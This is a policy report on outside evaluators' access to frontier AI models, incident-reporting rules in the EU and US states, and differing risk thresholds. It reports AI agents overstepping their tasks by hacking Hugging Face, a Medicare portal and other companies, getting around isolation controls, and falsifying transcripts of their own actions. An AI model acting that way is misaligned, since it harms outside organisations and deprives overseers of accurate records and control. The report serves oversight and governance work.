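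Internal records can show how a company uses a model and whether anyone is monitoring it. They could show, for instance, that nobody had read a monitoring system's alerts. Training information could show that a model had practiced on the questions in a safety test, which would make a good score meaningless. In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of autonomous AI, began a pilot that gave it access to some of this information. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI.

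The evaluator still sees only what the developer hands over, and may not know what is missing. The developer has to spend staff time collecting and checking the files, which may contain training methods that would be very valuable to rivals.

An evaluator working inside the company can ask for missing files. After the break-in at Hugging Face, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says they had planned to stay two days but spent six, over three visits. After the first visit they had questions about how OpenAI had put the data together. After the second they pointed out gaps, and OpenAI gave them a more complete set of transcripts. If OpenAI had sent them only one batch of files, they might have drawn conclusions from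 incomplete data.

OpenAI still chose the dates METR's investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR did not review OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. It could explain much of what the AI agents did, but could not judge whether the company had responded well. On-site access also takes the time of the employees who are busiest after an incident, and gives more people a chance to see or steal secrets.

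### What developers have allowed voluntarily

CAISI's agreements allow fairly deep access. According to NIST's May 2026 notice, they cover testing before and after release, joint research, and work in classified environments, where testers can use secret information about weapons and hacking. But outsiders cannot tell from the count of CAISI's evaluations which versions it tested, how long it had, or whether a developer changed anything as a result, and CAISI no longer publishes its assessments.

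SecureBio's test is better evidence that voluntary access can work, because SecureBio found a fault and OpenAI corrected it. However, the correction took about a week at most, and OpenAI released the model 22 days after first giving SecureBio access. A fault that took months of retraining to fix would be a harder test of OpenAI's willingness to cooperate.

Britain's experience shows how easily voluntary access can stop. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called this the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reported the refusal. Anthropic had reportedly given the model to similar American organizations,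 and it did not publicly explain the decision. Only a week earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release, so access depended on which company had built the model.

Later that month the White House's cyber office reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with Britain until American officials had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*). An unnamed official defended the request by saying "they're American companies". By October 11 the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

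A British law could have helped overcome Anthropic's refusal, for instance by making access a condition of selling the model in Britain. It would have helped less against the White House request, because the companies would have had to choose between two governments. An agreement between the governments would address that conflict more directly than a law in either country.

### When the tested version is not the released one

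AISI got early access to Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found it significantly better than earlier models at carrying out multi-step attacks. But AISI had tested the weaker of two versions. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes an early internal version and a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners.

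AISI later tested the stronger version on the same simulated attack, a 32-step break-in to a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations from Britain's AI safety agency* reports that it completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. The improvement was very probably real. Chance could easily produce that gap in so few attempts, but the stronger version was also the first model to complete both of AISI's attack simulations, and Epoch AI's comparison draws on several hacking tests.

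Testing early therefore gives the developer time to fix what is found, but the developer may then release a stronger model than the one evaluators tested. Suppose a safety framework required extra precautions for any model that completed this attack in at least half its attempts. The early version of Mythos Preview would have fallen below that threshold, and the version that partners received would have exceeded it.

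SecureBio began by testing an early version and received updated release candidates on November 6, a week before it finished. An access agreement could make this routine by requiring the developer to identify the version it will release and to allow a short retest if that version differs much from the earlier one. The evaluator's report should also name the version tested, so that nobody mistakes an old result for a current one.

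### Compulsory access in Europe and Illinois

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission the legal right to evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents leave doubt about compliance with the law, or when the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can ask for source code and for access to the model through the provider's software interface or other technical means. It may also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. If a provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

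A company that sells in Europe therefore cannot simply decline to give access, as Anthropic apparently did with the British institute. But Article 92 lets the Commission investigate without requiring a test before every release. The Commission must first see a reason to use this power, and it is unclear how far the power covers unreleased models, because the Act exempts research. Even with a legal right to source code, an office can do little with the code if it has too few people who can analyze it.

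Illinois has taken nearly the opposite approach, requiring yearly audits from 2028 whether or not anyone suspects a problem. If a developer has committed in its framework to testing each model for hacking ability before its own staff use it, the auditor can compare the test date with the date staff first had access. The auditor does not have to assess how good the model is at hacking.

A yearly audit also comes late for an industry that releases models every few weeks. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and Opus 5.5 three weeks later. An auditor who arrived the following summer could discover that Anthropic had skipped a test on one of them, but customers would have been using that model for months. Regular audits may still deter companies from skipping tests, since they know someone will check.

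Khan adds that the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to keep the customer, and that a compliance audit may not reveal whether the developer has redacted too much from its public reports. Illinois reduces the second problem by giving auditors the unredacted reports. But neither Illinois nor the EU guarantees the access that SecureBio was given voluntarily, to a model without safeguards three weeks before release.

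### OpenAI's mandatory evaluation

OpenAI's blueprint would come closer to requiring that kind of access. Once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess each model's capabilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and could recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

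However, CAISI could not block the release. If it missed a deadline set by law because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI wants to avoid a single gatekeeper, and the deadline would also stop officials from blocking a model by never finishing their work.

Khan argues that a mandatory evaluation without a veto is nearly advisory. This understates what a mandate would add, since today a developer can refuse the test altogether and the public seldom learns the result. Khan accepts that publicity and later lawsuits may be enough for most risks, but they are poorly suited to catastrophes, which a lawsuit cannot undo.

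The deadline is the weaker part of the plan. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers release 30 models a year that need evaluation, each evaluation takes ten people four weeks, and each evaluator can spend 40 weeks a year on this work. CAISI would need 30 evaluators to keep up, as long as the models arrived at a steady pace.

| Evaluators | Models a year | Evaluations CAISI can finish | Models released without a finished evaluation |
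|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Developers release models at irregular intervals. Kelly reports that Anthropic and OpenAI launched three between them on September 22, 2026. Suppose five arrive in the same week and CAISI has four weeks to evaluate them. Its 30 evaluators can do 120 staff-weeks of work in that time, enough for three models at 40 staff-weeks each. If the director divides the staff equally among all five, each model gets only 24 staff-weeks, so CAISI finishes none of the evaluations and the developers may release all five models.

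The duty becomes meaningless if one evaluation takes more evaluator-weeks than CAISI has before the deadline. With 30 evaluators and a one-week deadline, CAISI could not finish evaluating even one model. A developer would satisfy the law by handing over the model and waiting a week. A developer that expected a bad result could also submit its model when it knew CAISI was busy.

Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, or matching CAISI's funding to its workload. An extension would work well when several models arrive together. In the example with five models, three more weeks would let CAISI finish every evaluation. But if CAISI had only 20 evaluators for 30 models a year, it would fall ten evaluations further behind each year, and extensions would only lengthen the queue. It would need more staff, and Khan expects a shortage of experts to limit CAISI more than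 a shortage of computing power for tests.

Another part of OpenAI's blueprint would give developers some reason to wait by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A company that released a model early might then lose government customers. This would help only if the government did not accept an easier evaluation from somebody else. The blueprint would also leave developers free to share models with other trusted evaluators before or during CAISI's review. If that freedom had been law in September, the White House would have had more difficulty keeping new models from British testers.

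The mandatory evaluation would apply only before public release. For models that a company uses internally, OpenAI proposes periodic assessments by CAISI-certified private organizations. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally for some time before an assessor assessed it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In a 2026 essay, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposes that the American government secure access for independent evaluators. They would investigate serious incidents, and a few would stay at each developer permanently. The permanent evaluators would read internal messages and logs, ask to speak with executives, and have a direct line to the government. Amodei also wants evaluators inside each company, and ARI would station government examiners there.

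Leicht favors permanent access because companies make many dangerous decisions long before a release. An evaluator who sees only the finished model cannot object to the way a company set up its training. In the earlier example of a model that could break into water utilities, a resident evaluator might notice that engineers were still using it and call an official the same day. The evaluator could not order them to stop, because Leicht would leave that decision to the government.

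Leicht gives several reasons for using private evaluators instead of officials. The government doesn't have enough experts, while organizations such as METR already have them and know how the companies work. Several departments are competing to control AI policy, and expertise built up inside one could go to waste if another wins. Private evaluators could work for whichever department won. Leicht also thinks putting officials inside private companies would give the state too much influence over them.

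The most obvious objection to resident evaluators is security. They could leak training methods, carry one company's secrets to another, or become targets for foreign spies. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping sensitive files on their premises, recording what evaluators open, and withholding the model's weights, which evaluators seldom need to copy. Many employees already have access, so a few evaluators would add little to the existing risk. But some precautions would defeat the purpose of giving evaluators access. Evaluators who could not take notes would struggle to compare thousands of transcripts, so a law should stop developers from banning notes while letting them control where the notes are kept.

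Independence is harder to protect. People who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job there. An evaluator is also not fully independent if it has to think about its next invitation. METR says it was aware that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected its judgment about drafting and redactions. It stands by its conclusions and says that OpenAI removed nothing important without a note in the report. METR takes no payment from developers for such investigations, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in this one.

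Leicht replies that this problem is worse now, while companies can choose whether to let evaluators in, and that a government mandate would allow evaluators to be more critical. METR's experience supports this. A mandate would not remove the social pressure, so Leicht would also rotate evaluators and build up more organizations. He thinks METR is closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo Research, another evaluator, some way behind. Until more organizations can do it, the government would have few replacements for an evaluator that became too friendly with the developers, and it would need some experts of its own to notice that this had happened.

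Leicht would prefer a law but doubts that Congress will pass one in time. He would start by having the White House tell developers that it wants them to admit evaluators, and add formal agreements and legislation later. He expects the companies to comply because they do not want to endanger their stock market listings or their relations with the administration. This could work within weeks, faster than any statute. But officials used the same informal pressure in September to keep new models away from British testers. Evaluators admitted at the White House's informal request could lose their access the same way, perhaps when their findings embarrassed the administration.

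## Whether incident reports reach those who can act

Evaluators see only part of what a developer's models do, so governments often have to rely on the developer to tell them when something goes wrong. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it for three months. No AI law then in force clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in.

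### The Medicare breach

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later said the government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

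OpenAI did not notice at the time that one of its agents had breached an Australian government Medicare system. Five weeks later, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the break-in at Hugging Face, unaware of the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team recorded that breach by August 12, during a review of billions of test and training runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public.

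Services Australia has a security team on duty around the clock, but its staff checked that inbox only once a day. They read the email on September 11 and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post summarizing Guardian reporting, adds that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until September 22, although OpenAI had offered a briefing. Australia's acting prime minister, who had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month, said Altman did not mention the breach.

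News of the breach therefore took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. About 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it told anyone in Australia, and the last nine inside the Australian government. A deadline of 72 hours from discovery would have saved 26 days, and California's 15-day deadline would have saved 14. An agreed emergency contact could have saved most of the last nine at almost no cost.

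### What counts as an incident

A company has no duty to report an event that falls outside the legal definition of an incident, however short the deadline. Europe's definition may be narrower than it looks. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that this duty depends on a definition that legislators wrote for something else.

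The Act distinguishes a model, which is essentially a set of weights, from an AI system, which puts a model to some use. When legislators added the duties for models, they kept the existing definition of a serious incident, which had only systems in view. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
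- infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list suits a faulty medical device better than a model that attacks another company's computers. The Hugging Face incident involved roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, and some falsified the transcripts of their own actions. Read literally, the list did not require OpenAI to report any of this, because nobody died, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" here appears to mean physical objects.

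The European Commission has tried to close this gap without a new law. In its guidelines, it counts serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, requires signatories to report such a breach if their model led to it directly or indirectly. Neither document binds a court, but LawAI finds the Commission's reading compelling because the duty exists so that regulators learn of dangers they cannot see for themselves, and EU courts consider a law's purpose as well as its wording.

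According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient. OpenAI did not report an earlier incident, in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' login details. LawAI suspects that legal uncertainty was at least part of the reason OpenAI did not report it.

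LawAI is right about the wording, but the problem is smaller for cyberattacks than the text suggests. The Commission is the only enforcer of these rules and has said how it will read them, so a company that signed the code would take a considerable risk by not reporting a cyberattack. Other dangers are harder to fit under the rules. Suppose a model helped a customer design a pathogen and the police stepped in before anyone fell ill. That would be neither a cybersecurity breach nor one of the four listed harms. LawAI wants the AI Office to state that companies must report a material increase in any of the code's main risks, including biological weapons and loss of control.

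California's SB 53 has a similar weakness. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require physical harm. The fourth, a model's deception of its developer, counts only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, which LawAI thinks a developer cannot judge with confidence. The Medicare breach hurt nobody, so it almost certainly falls outside the law. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, and Fischer and Presta conclude that none of the year's breakouts has clearly met it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that both SB 53 and the AI Act mostly apply only after harm has occurred. This is a serious flaw when a developer can detect the theft of its model's weights but cannot see what the thief does with them.

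A California executive order has directed state officials to recommend a wider definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face. LawAI proposes that developers report a list of observable events, whether or not harm follows. The list includes a model's circumvention of its developer's controls and an autonomous cyberattack, and it would cover the Medicare breach. This list is easier to apply than a test of "materially increased" risk, because engineers can tell from their logs whether an agent broke into a server. LawAI would also let the state's Office of Emergency Services add categories without new legislation.

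### Who has to report

Even a good definition won't require a report if the law doesn't cover the model or the organization involved. The AI Act may not cover a model that its developer has never put on the European market. An internal OpenAI model that the company never intended to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI thinks the Act covered the incident largely because a second model also took part, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, during the incident. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI might not have had to report the incident in Europe.

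This matters for the Medicare breach, which also involved an internal agent. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about the breach. SB 53 does cover internal models, but only those trained with more than 10^26 operations, and public data do not confirm whether even the model behind the Hugging Face break-in met that threshold. LawAI proposes requiring frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. This would be simpler to enforce because a regulator could ask about a break-in without first establishing how much computation was used to train a secret model.

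Sometimes another organization is running the model. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, Fischer and Presta report, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. If the law does not say which of them must report, the lab and the developer can each leave it to the other. American officials have not settled this. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people in May, lists clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as work still to do. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for advanced AI.)

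When a model is freely downloadable, there may be no developer who can notice an incident. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Victims and security researchers would be the most likely to notice that worm. Matias and Zhang therefore call for independent incident reporting that does not depend on the largest companies.

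### Where the report goes, and how soon

The table applies each set of rules to the Medicare breach. The dates assume that OpenAI discovered the breach on August 12 and that the rules were already in force and covered it.

| Rules | Deadline | Recipient | Report due | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services | August 27 | Almost certainly not |
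| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | August 15 | Almost certainly not, and the act was not yet in force |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | 72 hours | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | August 15 | Almost certainly not, and the act was not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay; the code allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office | August 17 under the code | Uncertain, because the agent was internal and the definition is unclear |
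| White House demand of October 2026 | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still in design | August 12 | Probably, but the demand came two months later |

None of these recipients is in Australia, so OpenAI could have met every deadline in the table without telling Services Australia, the agency whose server its agent had entered. If the agent had left a way back in, Services Australia would have needed to know more urgently than any regulator in Sacramento or Brussels.

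OpenAI has since apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. An early report may be wrong and a full one may take weeks, so regulators can ask for a short notice first and the details later. SB 53 makes amended reports optional, so California may receive only the short notice.

Deadlines that start at discovery also reward a company for looking less carefully. The agent that attacked Hugging Face went on hacking for days, but OpenAI noticed only well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI, according to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. LawAI would therefore pair a wider definition with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. That duty might have helped Australia more than any deadline, because detection took longer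 than everything that followed.

### The false tip and the visa forms

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticized the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting it. As in Australia, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident.

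In the other incident, when a practice copy of a US government form failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

Neither incident would qualify under the state laws, because neither caused death, injury or enormous damage. The Commission's addition of cybersecurity breaches probably would not cover them either, since the model used a public web form and did not break into anything. Yet both are useful warnings. A model that invents evidence in a murder case could send detectives after an innocent person, and one that cannot tell a practice form from a real one could do much more harm with a bank transfer. LawAI's broader category, a model's circumvention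 of its developer's controls, might cover the visa forms, but only if the model got around controls that Anthropic had put in place.

### Who else hears, and what the recipient can do

An incident report is of little use to an office that cannot understand it or act on it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a government recipient needs to protect secrets, understand the technology, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and act impartially. No American body clearly meets all of these requirements. CAISI has the technical knowledge but little authority, and SB 53 gives California's emergency office no power to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report.

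The reports also lack detail. SB 53 requires only a brief account of what happened and when, why it counts as a critical safety incident, and whether the developer was using the model internally. An official reading such a report on the Hugging Face break-in could learn that agents had escaped a test but not how, which another developer would need to know to check its own systems. LawAI proposes letting the state compel records and testimony, bring in outside experts and publish its findings, and requiring developers to keep the evidence for five years.

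California also cannot pass reports to everyone who needs them. The emergency office and the attorney general may share them with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not with other developers exposed to the same failure. The public gets only a yearly summary. LawAI proposes confidential alerts to those developers and sharing with other states. Its proposal still omits foreign governments and the victims of an attack, so after a second Medicare breach, the developer and the state could follow the improved procedure fully without informing Australia. A better law would require the developer to notify the affected organization and the regulator at the same time.

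Kolt and colleagues suggested that developers share reports reciprocally, with only those that contribute reports receiving them. This gives a company a good reason to join. Reciprocity works better for lessons that can wait, but it is a poor rule for urgent warnings, because a developer that stays out may be running the same faulty test setup, and people outside the company would be harmed if its agents escaped.

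The Services Australia case shows that a recipient can respond slowly even when it has authority and staff. OpenAI's email described the flaw and offered supporting evidence, but the agency had no procedure for treating messages from AI developers as more urgent than other tips. Supporters of interfaces can fairly point out that imposing a deadline on OpenAI would not have fixed this. A separate problem is deciding what an emergency body should do once it understands the danger.

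### Washington asks for immediate disclosure

The visa forms prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In October the task force demanded that developers report such incidents at once and promptly repair any damage. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quoted its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". At its first formal meeting, the task force then adopted a charter and asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to work out how developers should report breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

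Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael nevertheless threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate with the government. The threat is credible because the government had already used export controls against Anthropic's models in June. But companies cannot tell from the threat which events they must report or what the penalty for reporting late would be, and officials could punish one company for a delay they had overlooked in another.

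A day after the task force's meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published a much more precise document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The document defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident can qualify without harming an outsider. If an agent attacks a company because a criminal tricked it with hidden instructions, that does not count, since someone directed the attack.

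The Medicare breach clearly fits this definition, because OpenAI asked for research on medical spending and the agent hacked a server. Hoefer thinks the visa forms also look much like a control incident. The false tip is less clear and depends on what limits Anthropic had set. The voluntary definition therefore works better for these cases than the definitions in the binding laws.

The practices also cover more of the process. They advise companies to create channels for outsiders to report incidents to them, which would have helped Hugging Face reach OpenAI. Later practices call for companies to preserve evidence, coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices also advise companies to score the severity of incidents, but the agencies leave a common scoring system to future work. All ten practices are voluntary, so a company can ignore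 them without breaking the law.

Legislators could combine the two October initiatives by writing the agencies' definition into law and replacing "immediately" with a deadline and a named recipient. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) argues that Congress could plausibly create such a reporting regime. Thallam also considers the year's incidents less mysterious than they seemed, blaming faults in test environments that companies could have prevented by following long-established cybersecurity standards. If so, prompt reports would be especially valuable because other companies could check for the same faults within the week.

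### Aviation, public health and finance

Other fields have reporting systems that AI regulators could copy. Gomez and colleagues draw on several, and three are particularly relevant:

- **Aviation.** Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, calls for investigations of near misses as well as accidents, under a no-blame principle.
- **Public health.** The International Health Regulations list diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new forms of human influenza, that a country must always report, however few cases it has.
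- **Finance.** The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets measurable thresholds for reporting computer failures and attacks at financial firms. Its criteria include whether an incident affects more than 10 percent of users or 100,000 clients, lasts more than 24 hours, or reaches at least two member states.

All three systems rest on law. DORA has the firmest legal basis because it binds firms directly. The health regulations bind governments, but the World Health Organization has few ways to punish a government that hides an outbreak. Aviation depends on a treaty and the national laws that implement it. A voluntary body could copy the principle of no-blame investigation, but it could not stop a prosecutor from using what a pilot or an engineer told it. The precedents therefore favor a statute that sets who must report and leaves much of the detail to the specialists who run each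 system.

A financial threshold would probably have missed the Medicare breach, which interrupted no service and affected one country. A list of events that must always be reported would have covered it if the list included "a model attacks an outside system". For AI, such a list looks better than a threshold based on damage, because a single escape can be alarming even when the agent does nothing harmful afterward.

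DORA also requires firms to group incidents that share a root cause and assess them together, which AI laws do not. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May, the Medicare portal in June and Hugging Face by July. If the same weakness in OpenAI's controls lay behind all three, a grouping rule would have required OpenAI to assess them as one large problem. SB 53 refers to harm in "a single incident", so the harm from three small incidents is not added together.

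Gomez and colleagues built an eight-step procedure from these models and applied it to ten AI incidents to decide which needed international coordination. The procedure requires some events to be reported immediately even if they cause no harm, including stolen weights and a developer's loss of control, and it groups incidents with a common cause. Five cases reached the highest level, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. Grouping mattered for sexual deepfakes, because one image might look minor but the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 an hour at its peak. The procedure discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which the researchers described as a near miss, even though it has a step for catching near misses. The test included only ten cases, judged by the people who designed it, so it cannot establish how well the procedure would work in practice.

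### Near misses and the fear of punishment

Near misses can reveal more than a single accident because they can expose a weakness that has almost caused many. The October practices define a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. According to Hoefer, the practices provide channels for reporting control near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. The EU has not clarified whether its reporting duty covers near misses, and California's SB 53 mostly does not cover them. LawAI would add them to SB 53, along with any other event that the developer believes matters to public safety or national security.

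Regulators could receive too many near-miss reports to review carefully. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. If one run in a million produced a near miss, every billion runs would generate 1,000 reports, and an office with a few staff might overlook the one that mattered. Regulators could ask for individual reports only when the same fault might affect other organizations right away, and receive the rest in a quarterly summary grouped by cause.

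Companies also fear that candid reports will be used against them. A useful report explains what failed, when engineers found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that the same details would help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. Criminal risk in the United States is currently limited, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access, and it is unclear who intended the access when an agent acted by itself. LawAI wants Congress to extend that law to developers who recklessly cause break-ins by agents. The change would encourage care, but it would also give reckless companies a strong reason not to write anything down.

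A legislature could reduce this conflict by barring prosecutors from using a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company that filed it. Prosecutors could still bring a case based on server logs, witnesses or the victim's own records, and a company that hid an incident would face a heavier penalty than one that reported it. Victims would lose some convenient evidence but would be more likely to learn that they were victims. Complete immunity would go too far, because a company could then run careless tests and escape the consequences by reporting what happened.

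Europe has taken a smaller step with the Code of Practice, under which reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could go further by treating providers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, and focus on monitoring them rather than imposing sanctions. To know whether a provider had reported every incident, the AI Office would also have to accept reports from employees, evaluators and the organizations that AI agents break into.

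## Whether institutions can share one set of thresholds

Reports of incidents and near misses are hard to compare when each institution sets its own threshold for danger. Laws mostly define thresholds by amounts of computing power, money and harm, while developers define them by what a model can do. The leading developers also disagree with one another.

### Four kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is the amount of computation used in training. The American state laws start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore face the EU's duties for systemic risk but none under the state laws. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it against the company's records. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Two models trained with the same amount of computation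 may pose very different risks if only one developer removed material on pathogens from the training data.

The $500 million revenue threshold for the states' heavier duties spares small companies a lot of paperwork, and officials can check the figure in a company's accounts. But a young company that has raised billions from investors and sold little could train one of the world's strongest models and still have only the lighter duties.

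Harm thresholds, such as the states' figure of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, are fairly easy to apply after a disaster. Applying them beforehand requires someone to predict whether a model might kill 50 people or five, and no test measures that directly.

The capability thresholds in developers' safety frameworks are the most directly tied to the danger, because they describe what a model could do or help someone do. A developer can act on one before anybody gets hurt. However, whether a model is judged to have crossed one depends on who runs the tests, how hard they try to draw out the capability, and how they interpret a phrase like "severe harm".

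A shared set could include all four kinds of threshold, since they suit different purposes. Computing power and revenue can determine which companies a law covers, a capability can show when a model needs more precautions, and a level of harm can define the disaster that everyone wants to prevent. Confusion starts when institutions use different definitions for the same purpose.

Even a single company can use more than one definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the term for the most extreme harms, such as threats to humanity's existence, and leaves California's definition to separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal duties, depends on the laws' computing thresholds. OpenAI's own safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, does not, and it may define catastrophic risk differently. If either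 company told an official that a model posed no catastrophic risk, the official would have to ask which definition the company was using.

### How three developers define dangerous hacking ability

Developers' safety frameworks have similar outlines. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 12 companies' policies explained how they would be updated, and eight set conditions for halting development. But policies with similar headings can contain very different commitments, as the three leading developers' treatment of hacking shows.

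Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has one critical level for hacking. OpenAI has two levels for each danger it tracks. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse, while a "Critical" one could open new routes. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the definition of Critical that OpenAI applied in August. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but none for hacking.

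| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| Top level for hacking | None | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal |
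| How the company decides | No hacking-specific method | Early-warning tests, with an alert before the model reaches the level | Tests and expert judgment, with precautions once the company cannot rule the level out |
| What follows | No hacking-specific commitment | Protection of the model's weights against well-resourced criminals and insiders, and a written safety case before outside release | Tighter security and monitoring during development, and stronger safeguards for release |

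If a regulator asked all three companies whether they had crossed "the cyber threshold", the answers would not be directly comparable because the companies define it differently. Google's level depends on how much extra harm attackers could do, and therefore partly on how good the defenders are, while OpenAI's Critical level depends on what the model can do without help. A model that made ordinary criminals far more effective but needed a person to guide each step might reach Google's level but not OpenAI's.

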